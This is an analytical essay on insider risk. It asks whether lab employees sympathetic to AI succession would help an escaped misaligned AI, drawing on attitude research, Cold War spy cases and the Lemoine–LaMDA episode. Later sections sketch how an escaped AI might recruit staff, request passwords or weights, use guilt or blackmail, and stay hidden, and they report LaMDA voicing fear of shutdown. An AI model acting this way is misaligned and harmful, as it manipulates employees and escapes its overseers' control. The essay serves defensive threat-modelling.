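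That last figure is probably too high for the employee's case. Glasman and Albarracín chose studies in which people formed an opinion about something new to them, such as a set of puzzles or a plan for compulsory university exams. Most participants were students in laboratories. Researchers measured behaviour immediately after asking for the opinion in 44% of the groups, and within two weeks in the rest. An employee might have formed an opinion about succession years before an AI asked for anything.

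The most recent large review, Conner and Norman (2025) in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, draws on studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. Across 426 of these studies, the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.30.

### What a correlation means for one person

The table uses a hypothetical group of 200 people, in which 100 approve of an act and 100, not necessarily the same 100, do it. For each average correlation, it shows how many of those who approve and how many of those who don't would act.

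| Review | Average correlation | Of 100 who approve, how many act | Of 100 who don't approve, how many act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker, 1969 | 0.15 | About 58 | About 42 |
| Conner and Norman | 0.30 | 65 | 35 |
| Kraus | 0.38 | 69 | 31 |
| Glasman and Albarracín | 0.52 | 76 | 24 |

At the average Kraus found, someone who guessed from opinions alone would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That accuracy would be very useful to a company selling soap, but an employer who relied on it would be wrong about almost a third of its staff.

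Helping an escaped AI would be much rarer than buying soap, and correlations are misleading for rare acts. Suppose again that 10,000 people have useful access and 200 of them are successionists. Suppose also that ten of the 10,000 would help the AI, and that five of those ten are successionists. A successionist would then be about fifty times as likely to help as anyone else, but the correlation between belief and help would be only about 0.11. A small correlation therefore doesn't rule out that a belief greatly raises the risk. The belief would still be a poor guide to any one person, because 195 of the 200 successionists would not help.

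A correlation also doesn't show that the opinion causes the act. People who already exercise tend to approve of exercise, for example. When researchers took account of past behaviour, the average in Conner and Norman fell from 0.30 to 0.14. The lower figure probably fits the employee better, since the employee has almost certainly never helped an escaped AI before.

Experiments give better evidence that opinions affect behaviour. Conner and Norman describe a 2016 analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues of 87 experimental programmes that had changed people's attitudes. On average, the programmes moved attitudes by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much people usually vary) and behaviour by 0.38. So persuading people tends to change what they do, at least for acts such as going for cancer screening, which carry no risk of prison.

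### Asking about the act itself

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein found that many early studies failed to predict behavior because researchers asked about something general, such as religion, and then tried to predict something specific, such as going to church on a given Sunday. Every act has four elements: what the person does, what they do it to, where, and when. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Ajzen and Fishbein concluded that an attitude strongly predicts an act only if it matches the act in at least the first two elements.

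The clearest demonstration is a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, which Frymier and Nadler summarise. Davidson and Jaccard asked 244 women four questions about birth control and then checked who used the pill over the next two years. The right-hand column below adds similarly specific questions about AI.

| What the women gave their attitude to | Correlation with using the pill | A similar question about AI |
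|---|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 | Should AI inherit the cosmos? |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 | Should this AI be free of human control? |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 | Should I help this AI get free? |
| Using them in the next two years | 0.57 | Should I help it tonight? |

Nobody knows what the correlations would be for the AI questions, but they would probably rise in the same way. Most of the increase for the pill came before the researchers mentioned any date. The important change was from asking people about a thing to asking them about using it themselves. The statement "AI should inherit the cosmos" doesn't mention the employee, a particular system or any action, so it predicts whether the employee would give away a password about as well as approval of birth control predicted whether someone would take the pill.

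A general belief predicts a broad pattern of behaviour better than it predicts any single act. In Frymier and Nadler's example, someone who cares about the environment might recycle, drive a hybrid car or eat local food, but it would be hard to guess which. Similarly, a successionist might attend symposiums, argue against AI regulation, choose to work on more autonomous systems, or object when colleagues delete an old model. Successionism could be a good guide to how many of these things someone does but a poor guide to whether they would help an AI escape.

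Wallace (1993), in *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, reviewed 240 studies and found that attitudes predict whether people approach or avoid something better than they predict whether people help or harm. This is another reason to expect successionists' opinions to predict which events they attend better than whether they help an AI at other people's expense.

By the same rule, a company should take a more specific statement much more seriously. An employee who says "if our model asked me to copy its weights, I would" has named the act, the system and themselves. They might still be joking, but the company no longer has to infer what they would do from their views on the cosmos.

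### Do ethicists live by their opinions?

Successionism is an abstract moral opinion, and most of the research is about more ordinary subjects, such as diets and vaccines. Philosophers who specialise in ethics are a closer comparison, because they form abstract moral opinions as part of their work. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014).

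The groups differed most in their opinions about charity and eating meat. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust report that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors from other departments. But 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors from other departments. Ethicists were therefore about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to consider eating this meat morally bad, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it at that meal.

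These figures don't prove hypocrisy, because the ethicists who ate meat could have been the ones who saw nothing wrong with it. A better sign of a gap is that only 27% said they ate no mammal meat in a typical week. Since 60% condemned eating it regularly, about a third of the ethicists must have condemned the practice and still eaten some. They may not have counted eating it occasionally as regular.

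Schwitzgebel and Rust also combined 17 measures of conduct, some self-reported and others observed. They checked whether professors voted, replied to emails that seemed to come from students, paid conference fees and took their rubbish with them. With each measure weighted equally, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Ethicists were neither more nor less likely than other professors to act on the opinions they expressed. However, Schwitzgebel (2011) noted in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that ethicists' behaviour matched their opinions most closely on voting, where they did better than the other groups, and least closely on charity, where they did worse.

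In a study published in 2019, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, on which ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat. So an abstract argument can change how some people live. It probably helps that someone giving up meat can start with one meal and try again every day, while someone who has decided in theory to help a worthy AI would get no such practice.

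Hypothetical questions about a specific act can mislead as well. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018) with a real version of the trolley problem, in which a person can harm one individual to save several others. Participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They believed that a machine was about to give the five mice a painful electric shock, and that they could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock.

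About 84% of the people who faced the cages pressed the button, choosing to harm the single mouse. Among a separate group who were only told about the situation, about 66% said they would press it. People's answers to standard trolley problems also failed to predict what they did with the mice, although the answers were related to how they felt about the decision. One button press is a crude measure of anyone's principles, so better tests might find a stronger link. But the result suggests that people don't always overstate what they would do, so the share of employees who say they would help an AI could be lower than the share who actually would.

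### Radical opinion and radical action

Terrorism researchers have a similar problem, because many people sympathise with a violent cause but very few commit violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate opinion from action and describe each as a pyramid, with fewer people towards the top.

The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about the cause to sympathisers, then to people who think violence for the cause is justified, and finally to people who feel a personal moral duty to take part in that violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing to activists who stay within the law, then to radicals who break it, and finally to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels, and someone high on one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other.

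McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99% of people with extremist opinions never act on them. At that rate, about two of the 200 imaginary successionists would act. But the comparison is rough. Successionists might be more likely to act, because typing a password involves no violence and could seem almost harmless, whereas most people couldn't bring themselves to plant a bomb even if they had the chance. On the other hand, they might be less likely to act, because most seem to have a theory about the universe rather than the grievance, enemy and comrades that extremists usually have.

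Many people also join radical groups without holding radical opinions. In McCauley and Moskalenko's research, people joined out of love for a friend or relative, for excitement or status, out of personal anger, or to escape trouble at home. Some adopted the group's ideology only afterwards. Likewise, an employee with no interest in succession might help an AI because they were fond of it or furious with their manager, and later use successionism to justify what they had done.

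*Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (2021), by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, pooled studies of extremist attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately to find what predicts each. Age, education and other background factors had only weak links to radicalisation. Some of the strongest links were with traits also linked to ordinary crime, such as poor self-control and thrill-seeking. If this carries over to AI labs, a successionist who enjoys breaking rules would be more worrying than one who writes careful essays about the posthuman future. But lab employees have usually passed job interviews and years of exams, so their self-control probably varies less than that of the people in these studies.

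### What would make a successionist more likely to act

The most important difference between successionists is probably whether they see humanity's replacement as a duty. Conner and Norman list moral conviction among the features that make an attitude a better guide to behaviour, and it also separates the top level of McCauley and Moskalenko's opinion pyramid from the level below. Most successionists, including Derek Shiller, do not call humanity's replacement a duty. Strict utilitarians who think succession would be best are the main exception.

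A personal stake can also make opinions a much better predictor of behaviour. In 1982, John Sivacek and William Crano studied students' reactions to a proposal for compulsory exams. Glasman and Albarracín report that opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with behaviour among students who thought the exams would affect them strongly. The correlation was 0.24 among those with a low stake and 0.17 among those with a moderate one. The study included only 96 students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

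Most successionists have a lot to lose by helping a misaligned AI. An employee who gave an AI a password could lose their job, their freedom and perhaps their life, while any benefit to the cosmos might come long afterwards. Helping would be more attractive to someone who was dying and believed the AI would save them, or who expected to lose everything if the lab shut the project down.

Direct experience probably matters too. When a housing shortage at Cornell University forced some first-year students to sleep on cots in dormitory lounges, Dennis Regan and Russell Fazio asked students for their opinions and offered them ways to act, such as signing a petition or joining a committee. Frymier and Nadler note that students with proper rooms and students on cots held similar opinions. But in Glasman and Albarracín's figures, the correlation between opinion and action was 0.42 for the students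 on cots and 0.04 for the others.

Nobody has experienced AI succession, but lab employees have plenty of experience with particular AI systems. Someone who has worked with a model every day and thinks its developers treat it badly has an opinion about the same system that might ask for help. Their affection for that model could predict what they would do much better than their opinion about the future of intelligence, and many people who feel such affection aren't successionists. Conner and Norman also find that feelings about an act tend to predict it better than beliefs about its benefits. To help a misaligned AI, an employee persuaded by Sutton's four stages of the universe would still have to at least tolerate lying to colleagues.

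Opinions predict behavior better when people have repeated them, are sure of them and have heard only one side. In one experiment that Glasman and Albarracín reviewed, the correlation between attitudes and behavior rose from 0.30 to 0.48 when people had expressed their attitude several times. Speakers such as Sutton and Faggella have repeated their views for years and presumably hold them firmly. A researcher who says something shocking over drinks after a symposium may not have the same opinion a month later. Almost everyone at a frontier lab has heard the arguments that AI could be dangerous, which should make successionist opinions there less stable than in a group that heard only one side.

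People are more likely to act on a belief if they belong to a group whose members expect one another to act. Conner and Norman report that people are more likely to carry out an intention that fits how they see themselves. The recruits McCauley and Moskalenko describe often followed friends into a group. Successionists have some events and social media accounts but nothing like a party or a cell, and few of them agree on what to do. Most of the people around a lab employee would also be appalled if that employee helped a misaligned AI. A small circle of friends who had privately promised to protect an AI would be more likely to act, even if their opinions were no more extreme than Faggella's.

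The most important change on the night of the escape could be that the AI asks an employee for help. A successionist might go through a whole career without looking for a way to help an AI, but a message asking for a password would make them decide whether to give it. Even a question can affect behaviour. Conner and Norman cite studies in which researchers asked people how much they would regret failing to do something, such as attending a cervical screening. People's intentions then predicted their behaviour better. An AI could easily ask the employee a similar question, such as whether they would regret letting it die.

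Stated beliefs may predict behaviour less well when an act is difficult and social pressure to do it is strong. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, analysed 797 studies and found an average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour when difficulty and social pressure were both average. When both were well above average, the correlation fell to 0.30. Copying out model weights is difficult and dangerous, so even a committed successionist might not manage it, and a lab that puts strong pressure on staff to report an escape should get reports from people of all opinions. Successionist beliefs are more likely to make a difference when the AI needs something easy that nobody would notice, such as an employee staying silent for a few hours.

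## How often did ideological sympathy turn past insiders into spies?

Unlike most acts that psychologists study, helping an escaped AI would probably carry a risk of prison. The closest historical comparison is to scientists and officials who gave secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s because they believed in its cause. Like an AI lab's employees, they had privileged access, and many thought they were serving humanity. About one American Communist in 200 had secret ties to Soviet intelligence. The share was probably higher, perhaps several per cent, among sympathisers who worked on the atomic bomb.

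### Klaus Fuchs

The German physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the Communist Party as a student, after deciding that the moderate left could do nothing to stop the Nazis. He fled to Britain, where the physicist Rudolf Peierls asked him in 1941 to help with war work. When Fuchs learned that the work was for an atomic bomb, he decided on his own to tell the Soviet Union and found a contact through a member of the Communist Party.

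In his signed confession of January 1950, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he at first meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that the atomic bomb project existed. When they asked for details, he agreed to supply them. He began by passing on mainly his own work. After he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb, he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb. He called this "the worst I have done".

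Fuchs gave his reasons in another part of the confession, which was read out in court and reprinted in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He had complete confidence in Soviet policy, and he believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He liked his colleagues, so he kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called controlled schizophrenia.

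After the war, Fuchs came to disapprove of much that the Soviet Union was doing and became more selective about what he handed over. In 1949 he stopped going to meetings. He was later sentenced to 14 years in prison, and the National Archives notes that his conviction rested solely on his own confession.

Fuchs's colleagues had suspected nothing. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, said that when the scientists discussed sharing their knowledge with other countries, Fuchs was neither keen nor reluctant. An AI searching for outspoken sympathisers would have overlooked him, but he was himself looking for someone to help.

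### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall was an 18-year-old physics student at Harvard when the Manhattan Project, the American-led atomic bomb programme, hired him. He reached Los Alamos in January 1944, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. That autumn he contacted the Soviets himself. *Secret messages that unmasked Stalin's spies* (Cathcart, 1996) quotes a Soviet cable from November describing a visit to Hall by Sergei Kurnakov, an agent in New York. Kurnakov found him "politically developed" and left with a report on Los Alamos and the names of its key staff.

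The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, which relies on a 1997 book by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, reports that Hall then met his old Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, in New Mexico. Hall gave him a written description of implosion, the technique of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives, and Sax carried it to Kurnakov. Hall supplied more details twice in 1945, and the Nuclear Museum says he passed on further information from Chicago after the war.

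In 1997 Hall wrote that he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression", and had thought the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb too. He wrote this more than fifty years after he spied, so he may have made his motives sound better than they were, and he evidently already shared Kurnakov's politics when they met. But the argument about monopoly doesn't depend on communism. A lab employee who feared one company controlling the most powerful AI could reason the same way and release a model without wanting AI to replace humanity.

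Hall withstood FBI questioning, and prosecutors couldn't use the decoded cables against him because the codebreaking was still secret. Cathcart thought Hall's role was "minor at best" beside that of Fuchs, but Albright and Kunstel believe Hall told the Soviets about implosion before Fuchs did. Even if Hall came second, his report would have helped Soviet scientists check whether Fuchs was telling the truth.

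### Sympathisers who held back

Many other people on the project had communist friends or a communist past, and most of them don't seem to have passed on anything. The most famous was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, whose wife and brother had both been party members. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from the agency's files in the 1990s. According to his *Yellow Notebook No.1*, the KGB noted in January 1943 that "the neighbors", its name for Soviet military intelligence, had been cultivating Oppenheimer since the previous June and that his recruitment "does not seem possible". The note may mean that he was unwilling, or only that a rival agency was already cultivating him. Most historians think he never spied.

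Clarence Hiskey is harder to classify. He was a chemist at Columbia University who had joined the Communist Party in about 1936. In March 1942, while walking a friend to the subway, he mentioned a bomb that could destroy the whole city. When the friend scoffed, Hiskey got annoyed and said much more than he had intended. Then he regretted it and swore the friend to silence. The friend said he hoped the Soviets knew about the bomb, and Hiskey said he hoped so too.

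The friend reported all this to Soviet intelligence, which made plans to recruit Hiskey. At dinner the next month, Hiskey avoided the word "bomb", but he asked whether the friend wanted a job on the project and said that some 16 universities were working on the problem. In 1943 he told the friend about his new post in Chicago. The Joint Committee's report includes him among people accused of atomic espionage whose cases had not been tested in court. Judging by that first conversation, he sympathised with the Soviet Union and knew a secret it badly wanted, but he revealed the secret out of pique and then tried to take it back. A successionist at a lab might likewise be a danger mainly because they talk too freely to someone they trust.

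Bertel Broda, a scientist in Cambridge, England, and a longtime communist, wrote a report on the atomic work in 1942 and gave it to a friend, whom the KGB called Edith, to pass on. When Edith asked him to meet a Soviet officer, he hesitated, saying he had already written down everything he knew. Edith reassured him that the arrangements were sound. In January 1943 he met the officer at an underground station and within an hour and a half had agreed to supply regular reports. Broda was clearly willing to help before anyone asked him, but he might have stopped at one report if Edith hadn't persuaded him to continue.

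### Estimating a rate

In 1943 the US Army began a secret project, Venona, to decode Soviet cables. The historians Haynes and Klehr, in *Venona* (1999), count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents of the United States whom the decoded messages show to have had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. They add that most Soviet spies were Communists, though not all. Historians usually put the American party's membership in the 1940s at somewhere between 50,000 and 80,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives

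349 ÷ 80,000 = 0.44%

349 ÷ 50,000 = 0.70%

or between one member in 230 and one in 140.

This figure is too high for several reasons. Some of the 349 were not Communists, and a covert relationship did not necessarily involve spying. Investigators identified fewer than half of them by their real names, and because the Soviets often changed codenames, one person could be counted twice. Walter and Miriam Schneir accept that the party supplied recruits for Soviet intelligence, but they doubt that the individual messages are always accurate and complain that Haynes and Klehr barely acknowledge the cables' weaknesses as a source. Members also came and went, so many more than 80,000 people must have belonged to the party at some point in the decade.

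Other flaws make the rate too low. The codebreakers read only a fraction of the messages. More importantly, most Communists, such as dockworkers and teachers, had no secrets to give. Including them is like counting successionists who have never worked at an AI lab when estimating how many would help an escaped AI.

The atomic project gives a better idea of what sympathisers did when they had access. The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work, but that only a few hundred knew enough to give away the most important secrets. At least five participants, or one in 40,000, spied wholly or partly out of communist conviction. They were Fuchs, Hall, Broda, Los Alamos machinist David Greenglass and Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium.

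The share of sympathisers who became spies depends on how many sympathisers there were, and nobody seems to have counted them. Gusterson (2023) refers to "so many communists and communist sympathizers" at Los Alamos. Five spies would be 2.5% of the sympathisers with useful access if there were 200 such people across the three countries, or 10% if there were only 50.

Five spies is also a minimum, and the rate would double if there were ten. The cables mention a source called Fogel, apparently a scientist or engineer on the project, whose real name Haynes and Klehr did not know. The Italian-born physicist Bruno Pontecorvo defected to the Soviet Union in 1950 and may have spied before he left.

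For comparison, Taylor and Snow, who studied why Americans commit treason, estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever do so.

| Group | Spies or covert contacts | Size of group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Communist Party in the 1940s | 349 | 50,000 to 80,000 | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Everyone who worked on the atomic project | At least 5 | About 200,000 | At least 0.0025% |
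| Communist sympathisers with useful access to the project | At least 5 | 50 to 200 (a guess) | At least 2.5% to 10% |
| People with access to US classified information (Taylor and Snow) | Not given | Not given | Under 0.001% |

Even allowing for large errors, sympathisers were hundreds of times more likely to spy than the average person with access, though most sympathisers did not spy.

Of the 200 hypothetical successionists with useful access to a lab, about one would help a misaligned AI at the party's rate, and between five and twenty would at the atomic rate. But the atomic spies had several years to act, and Soviet officers were looking for them the whole time. If an AI escaped and needed help within a day, fewer people would have time to talk themselves into helping.

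Even a few spies could help an adversary substantially. The Joint Committee thought that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass together had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, and it didn't yet know about Hall.

### Spies since 1947

The best figures for later decades come from the US Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, and groups them by when they began. The two columns on motives show the share of people for whom each motive was the only or main one.

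| Began spying | People | Divided loyalties | Money | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 22% | 44% | 51% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 18% | 63% | 64% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 35% | 37% | 59% |

Over the whole period, divided loyalties were the main motive for about a quarter of the spies. Herbig includes in this category anyone who put another country or cause before the United States, so it covers more than ideology. One example is Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who grew up in British Palestine and gave classified documents to Israel. He was attached to a country and its people. Successionists can't be attached in the same way to the AIs they hope for, because those AIs mostly don't exist yet.

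The jump to 35% therefore doesn't show that ideological spying is coming back. Herbig suggests that better travel and communications help people keep foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. The later figures also include more leaks, export violations and thefts of trade secrets. For ideology alone, War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach* describes a decline. Hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they thought communism offered humanity a brighter future. Only a trickle followed, with very few since the late 1970s. Herbig's data begin in 1947, after the initial wave had passed.

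PERSEREC has since broadened its research. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) cover every publicly known case in which someone deliberately removed Defense Department resources without permission, so their cases aren't a direct continuation of Herbig's series.

More than half the spies in each period volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Many of the volunteers in the 1980s were young servicemen who wanted money and usually got none. Still, a security team that watched only for outside recruiters would probably miss most spies, including Fuchs and Hall.

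These figures are shares of known spies, so they don't measure how many Americans with security clearances admired Cuba or the Soviet Union and never passed on secrets.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was one of the few ideological spies of the later period, and among the most damaging. She was the leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the US military. She spied for Cuba for about 16 years until her arrest in September 2001, memorising documents at the office and typing them up at home. She took almost no money beyond her expenses.

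Montes was recruited through a friend rather than by contacting an embassy herself. As a graduate student in Washington, she was openly angry about American policy in Central America. According to US prosecutors, a fellow student, Marta Velázquez, introduced her to a Cuban intelligence officer in 1984. Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the following year.

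At her sentencing in 2002, Montes called American policy towards Cuba cruel and unfair and said she had "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". That puts her at the top of McCauley and Moskalenko's pyramid of opinion, among people who feel a personal duty to act. Herbig observes that spies with divided loyalties often describe their spying as helping. Kendall Myers, a State Department official who spied for Cuba with his wife for three decades, said they had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution. Kadish thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

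As Herbig also warns, caught spies have obvious reasons to describe themselves generously. But a successionist could easily think in these terms at the time. An employee asked for a password might see giving it as helping a frightened mind that the company was about to delete, and probably not as betraying eight billion people.

### What the Soviet Union could offer

The comparison between past spies and successionists is weakest on practical support. About half of the spies in Herbig's study who began before 1980 were recruits, and foreign intelligence services had recruited nearly four-fifths of those. The American Communist Party helped Soviet intelligence find candidates. Vassiliev's notes describe a party official who knew which members kept their membership secret and regularly suggested people to approach.

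Once someone had agreed to spy, a professional handler kept them spying. Herbig quotes a CIA study which found that good handlers aim to stabilise and reassure a spy, and that the relationship can become intense. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, wrote to his handlers in 2000, "I hate silence", and begged them at least to say goodbye. Handlers could also help a spy escape. Shortly before Greenglass's arrest, the Soviets gave him $5,000 and instructions for reaching Russia through Mexico. A successionist who helped an AI would have no embassy to run to, and perhaps no country willing to take them in.

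Most of the spies also had an enemy. Fuchs had seen the Nazis take over his country, and Montes believed the United States was bullying Cuba. Successionists don't usually hate anyone, and many like the labs they work for. This could change if they came to believe that developers were enslaving conscious beings.

Fuchs and Hall began spying when the Soviet Union was fighting on the same side as the United States and Britain. The Joint Committee thought that May, among others, might have told himself that an ally deserved all possible help and that scientists ought to share their discoveries. An employee who helped an AI escape its developers would find it much harder to pretend that everyone was on the same side. Even after he began to have doubts, Fuchs believed that "Russia would build a new world and that I would take part in it". Most successionists would have less to look forward to,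 because someone who expects AI to replace humanity may not expect to take part in the world that follows.

Fuchs could also change his mind. He spied for about seven years, and as his doubts grew he passed on less information and then stopped. An employee who copied out a model's weights would have no such chance, because one act could be enough and nobody could reverse it. Needing only one act makes the employee more dangerous than a spy who has to keep going, although knowing it was irreversible might also make them more reluctant.

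All these differences except the last suggest that successionists would help an AI less often than communists helped the Soviet Union. The main reason to expect more help is that the AI could do its own recruiting. Soviet intelligence was often slow and clumsy. In 1943 a source codenamed Quantum offered to explain his scientific findings, but only in person and only to one Soviet official. Moscow took so long to reply that the official was on his way home before anyone could arrange a meeting. An AI could answer in seconds, at any hour, and could have the same conversation with hundreds of employees, adjusted to suit each one. It could be the cause they believed in as well as their recruiter and handler, and might reassure a nervous employee better than any of Hanssen's contacts reassured him.

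The Soviets pressed small sums of money on their atomic spies, $500 in May's case, partly to blackmail them later. An AI might also use the record of a first favour for blackmail. That favour could be small, since even Fuchs originally planned to reveal only that the bomb project existed. An escaped AI's first request could be to find out whether anyone had noticed it was gone.

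## Has anyone in the AI industry acted on an AI's behalf?

No AI company appears to have publicly accused an employee of knowingly helping a misaligned AI. The closest known cases are milder. A Google engineer broke confidentiality for a chatbot he believed was a person. Another man, who as a teenager had said he sided with machines over humanity, founded an institute to help create them, but later became one of the best-known opponents of building them.

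### Blake Lemoine's "coworker"

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI group. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he was testing whether the company's chatbot, LaMDA, showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. After talking to it for several months, he came to believe it was a living being. TechTarget reports that he identifies as a Christian mystic and based this belief on his spiritual views.

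Lemoine first tried to persuade Google. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes how he transcribed nine conversations with LaMDA and submitted an argument that it was sentient. In one conversation, LaMDA called itself a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off. Lemoine's argument was more cautious than his later reputation suggests. He wrote in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, an internal document marked confidential, that "we can't answer that question definitively at this point" but that people should take it seriously. According to SciFi.radio, he and a collaborator took their evidence to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who later played down the risk of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Google rejected their evidence.

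Lemoine told Wired that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, and that after he invited one to his house, LaMDA talked to the lawyer and chose to hire him. Lemoine also said that Google sent the lawyer a letter ordering him to stop, which Google denied. Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022. The Washington Post reported that, just before losing access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues and asked them to take good care of LaMDA in his absence.

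A few days later he published the conversation. In a post that Dazed reproduced, he wrote that Google might call this sharing proprietary property, but he called it sharing a discussion with "one of my coworkers". Lemoine (2022) explained that he and his collaborator had combined several chat sessions and edited some of their own prompts, but never LaMDA's responses. Readers therefore couldn't always trust the wording of the questions, which matters because leading questions can strongly influence what a chatbot writes.

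Google fired him that July and gave his disclosures, rather than his beliefs, as the reason, saying he had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies". It also called his claims about sentience "wholly unfounded".

Lemoine acted because he believed LaMDA was a person, and he doesn't seem to have wanted AI to replace anyone. He said LaMDA wanted Google to acknowledge it as an employee rather than as property, to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, and to put the wellbeing of humanity first. Little in that list would appeal to a successionist. When Futurism interviewed him later, he still believed that some AI agents were sentient.

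Lemoine's actions don't count as active collaboration, because there was no sign that LaMDA was trying to escape or gain power, and he campaigned for it under his own name. But he had most of what a willing helper would need. He was sincere, his belief concerned one particular system, he had access to it, and he gave up his job for it. LaMDA was also far less capable than the AI systems of 2026. It generated several possible replies and chose the highest-rated one, and it probably had no plan to win him over. An AI that did have such a plan might not find it very hard to recruit someone like him, whatever that person believed about the long-term future.

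### Michael Druggan's departure from xAI

Michael Druggan was a successionist. He defended the idea in public while working at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and then left in 2025. Outsiders can't be sure whether he resigned or xAI dismissed him, and a dismissal could have been over his opinion, the publicity or something unrelated. We can only guess whether Musk would tolerate such views in an employee, though he has complained for years about Larry Page's.

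There is no public evidence that Druggan improperly helped an AI. If xAI did dismiss him for his posts, that would be evidence of how the company reacts to successionists, but it wouldn't show that he was dangerous.

Another former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has accused the company of punishing the opposite attitude, concern about safety. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he is suing over his dismissal in September 2025. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety while developing its Grok chatbot, and that it fired him before he could give a planned presentation to its leaders. His lawsuit may eventually force both sides to produce evidence about why he lost his job. Druggan's case has no such process, so it's weak evidence for any theory about what successionists do or what happens to them.

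### Yudkowsky's first allegiance

As a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, though he later argued that it would kill everyone. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, quotes his 1998 declaration that his first allegiance was to "the Singularity, not humanity". The Singularity is the point at which people create minds smarter than their own and can no longer predict what follows. Yudkowsky didn't know whether it would upgrade people or take them apart for atoms, but he wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

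Yudkowsky's reasoning, set out in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), was that moral questions have true answers, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would drop any arbitrary goals its makers had given it and adopt goals it could justify. He gave an 85% chance that this became certain at some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. But he had no idea whether the right goals would include keeping people alive. He concluded that "we're dead" if superintelligences still needed atoms and didn't consider humans valuable.

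That possibility had made him less comfortable. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, which he posted to a mailing list in September 1998, he wrote that he had once been sure that ethical machines would let him survive, but no longer was. He also said, in a passage that den Otter (1998) quoted in a reply, that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race as his only reward.

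Yudkowsky was in effect a conditional successionist, but he expected any superintelligence to be moral and so to meet the condition. Yudkowsky (1998) argued that if something really was the moral thing to do, people could rely on superintelligent beings to see that too. In December 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he didn't see why more intelligence would rule that out. Yudkowsky had already conceded that if superintelligent beings weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". But in another message that month, he wrote that what mattered was that the intelligence should exist, and that after that, "I've handed over the responsibility."

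He organised his working life around this belief, founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 in the hope of bringing the Singularity about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he reserved the name "Singularitarian" for people who worked towards it, excluding those who merely thought it likely. He graded their commitment: 25% for helping when an opportunity came along, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them. He admitted that for many supporters activism might for now mean "waiting for something to do". A message from an escaped AI would give these supporters a way to act.

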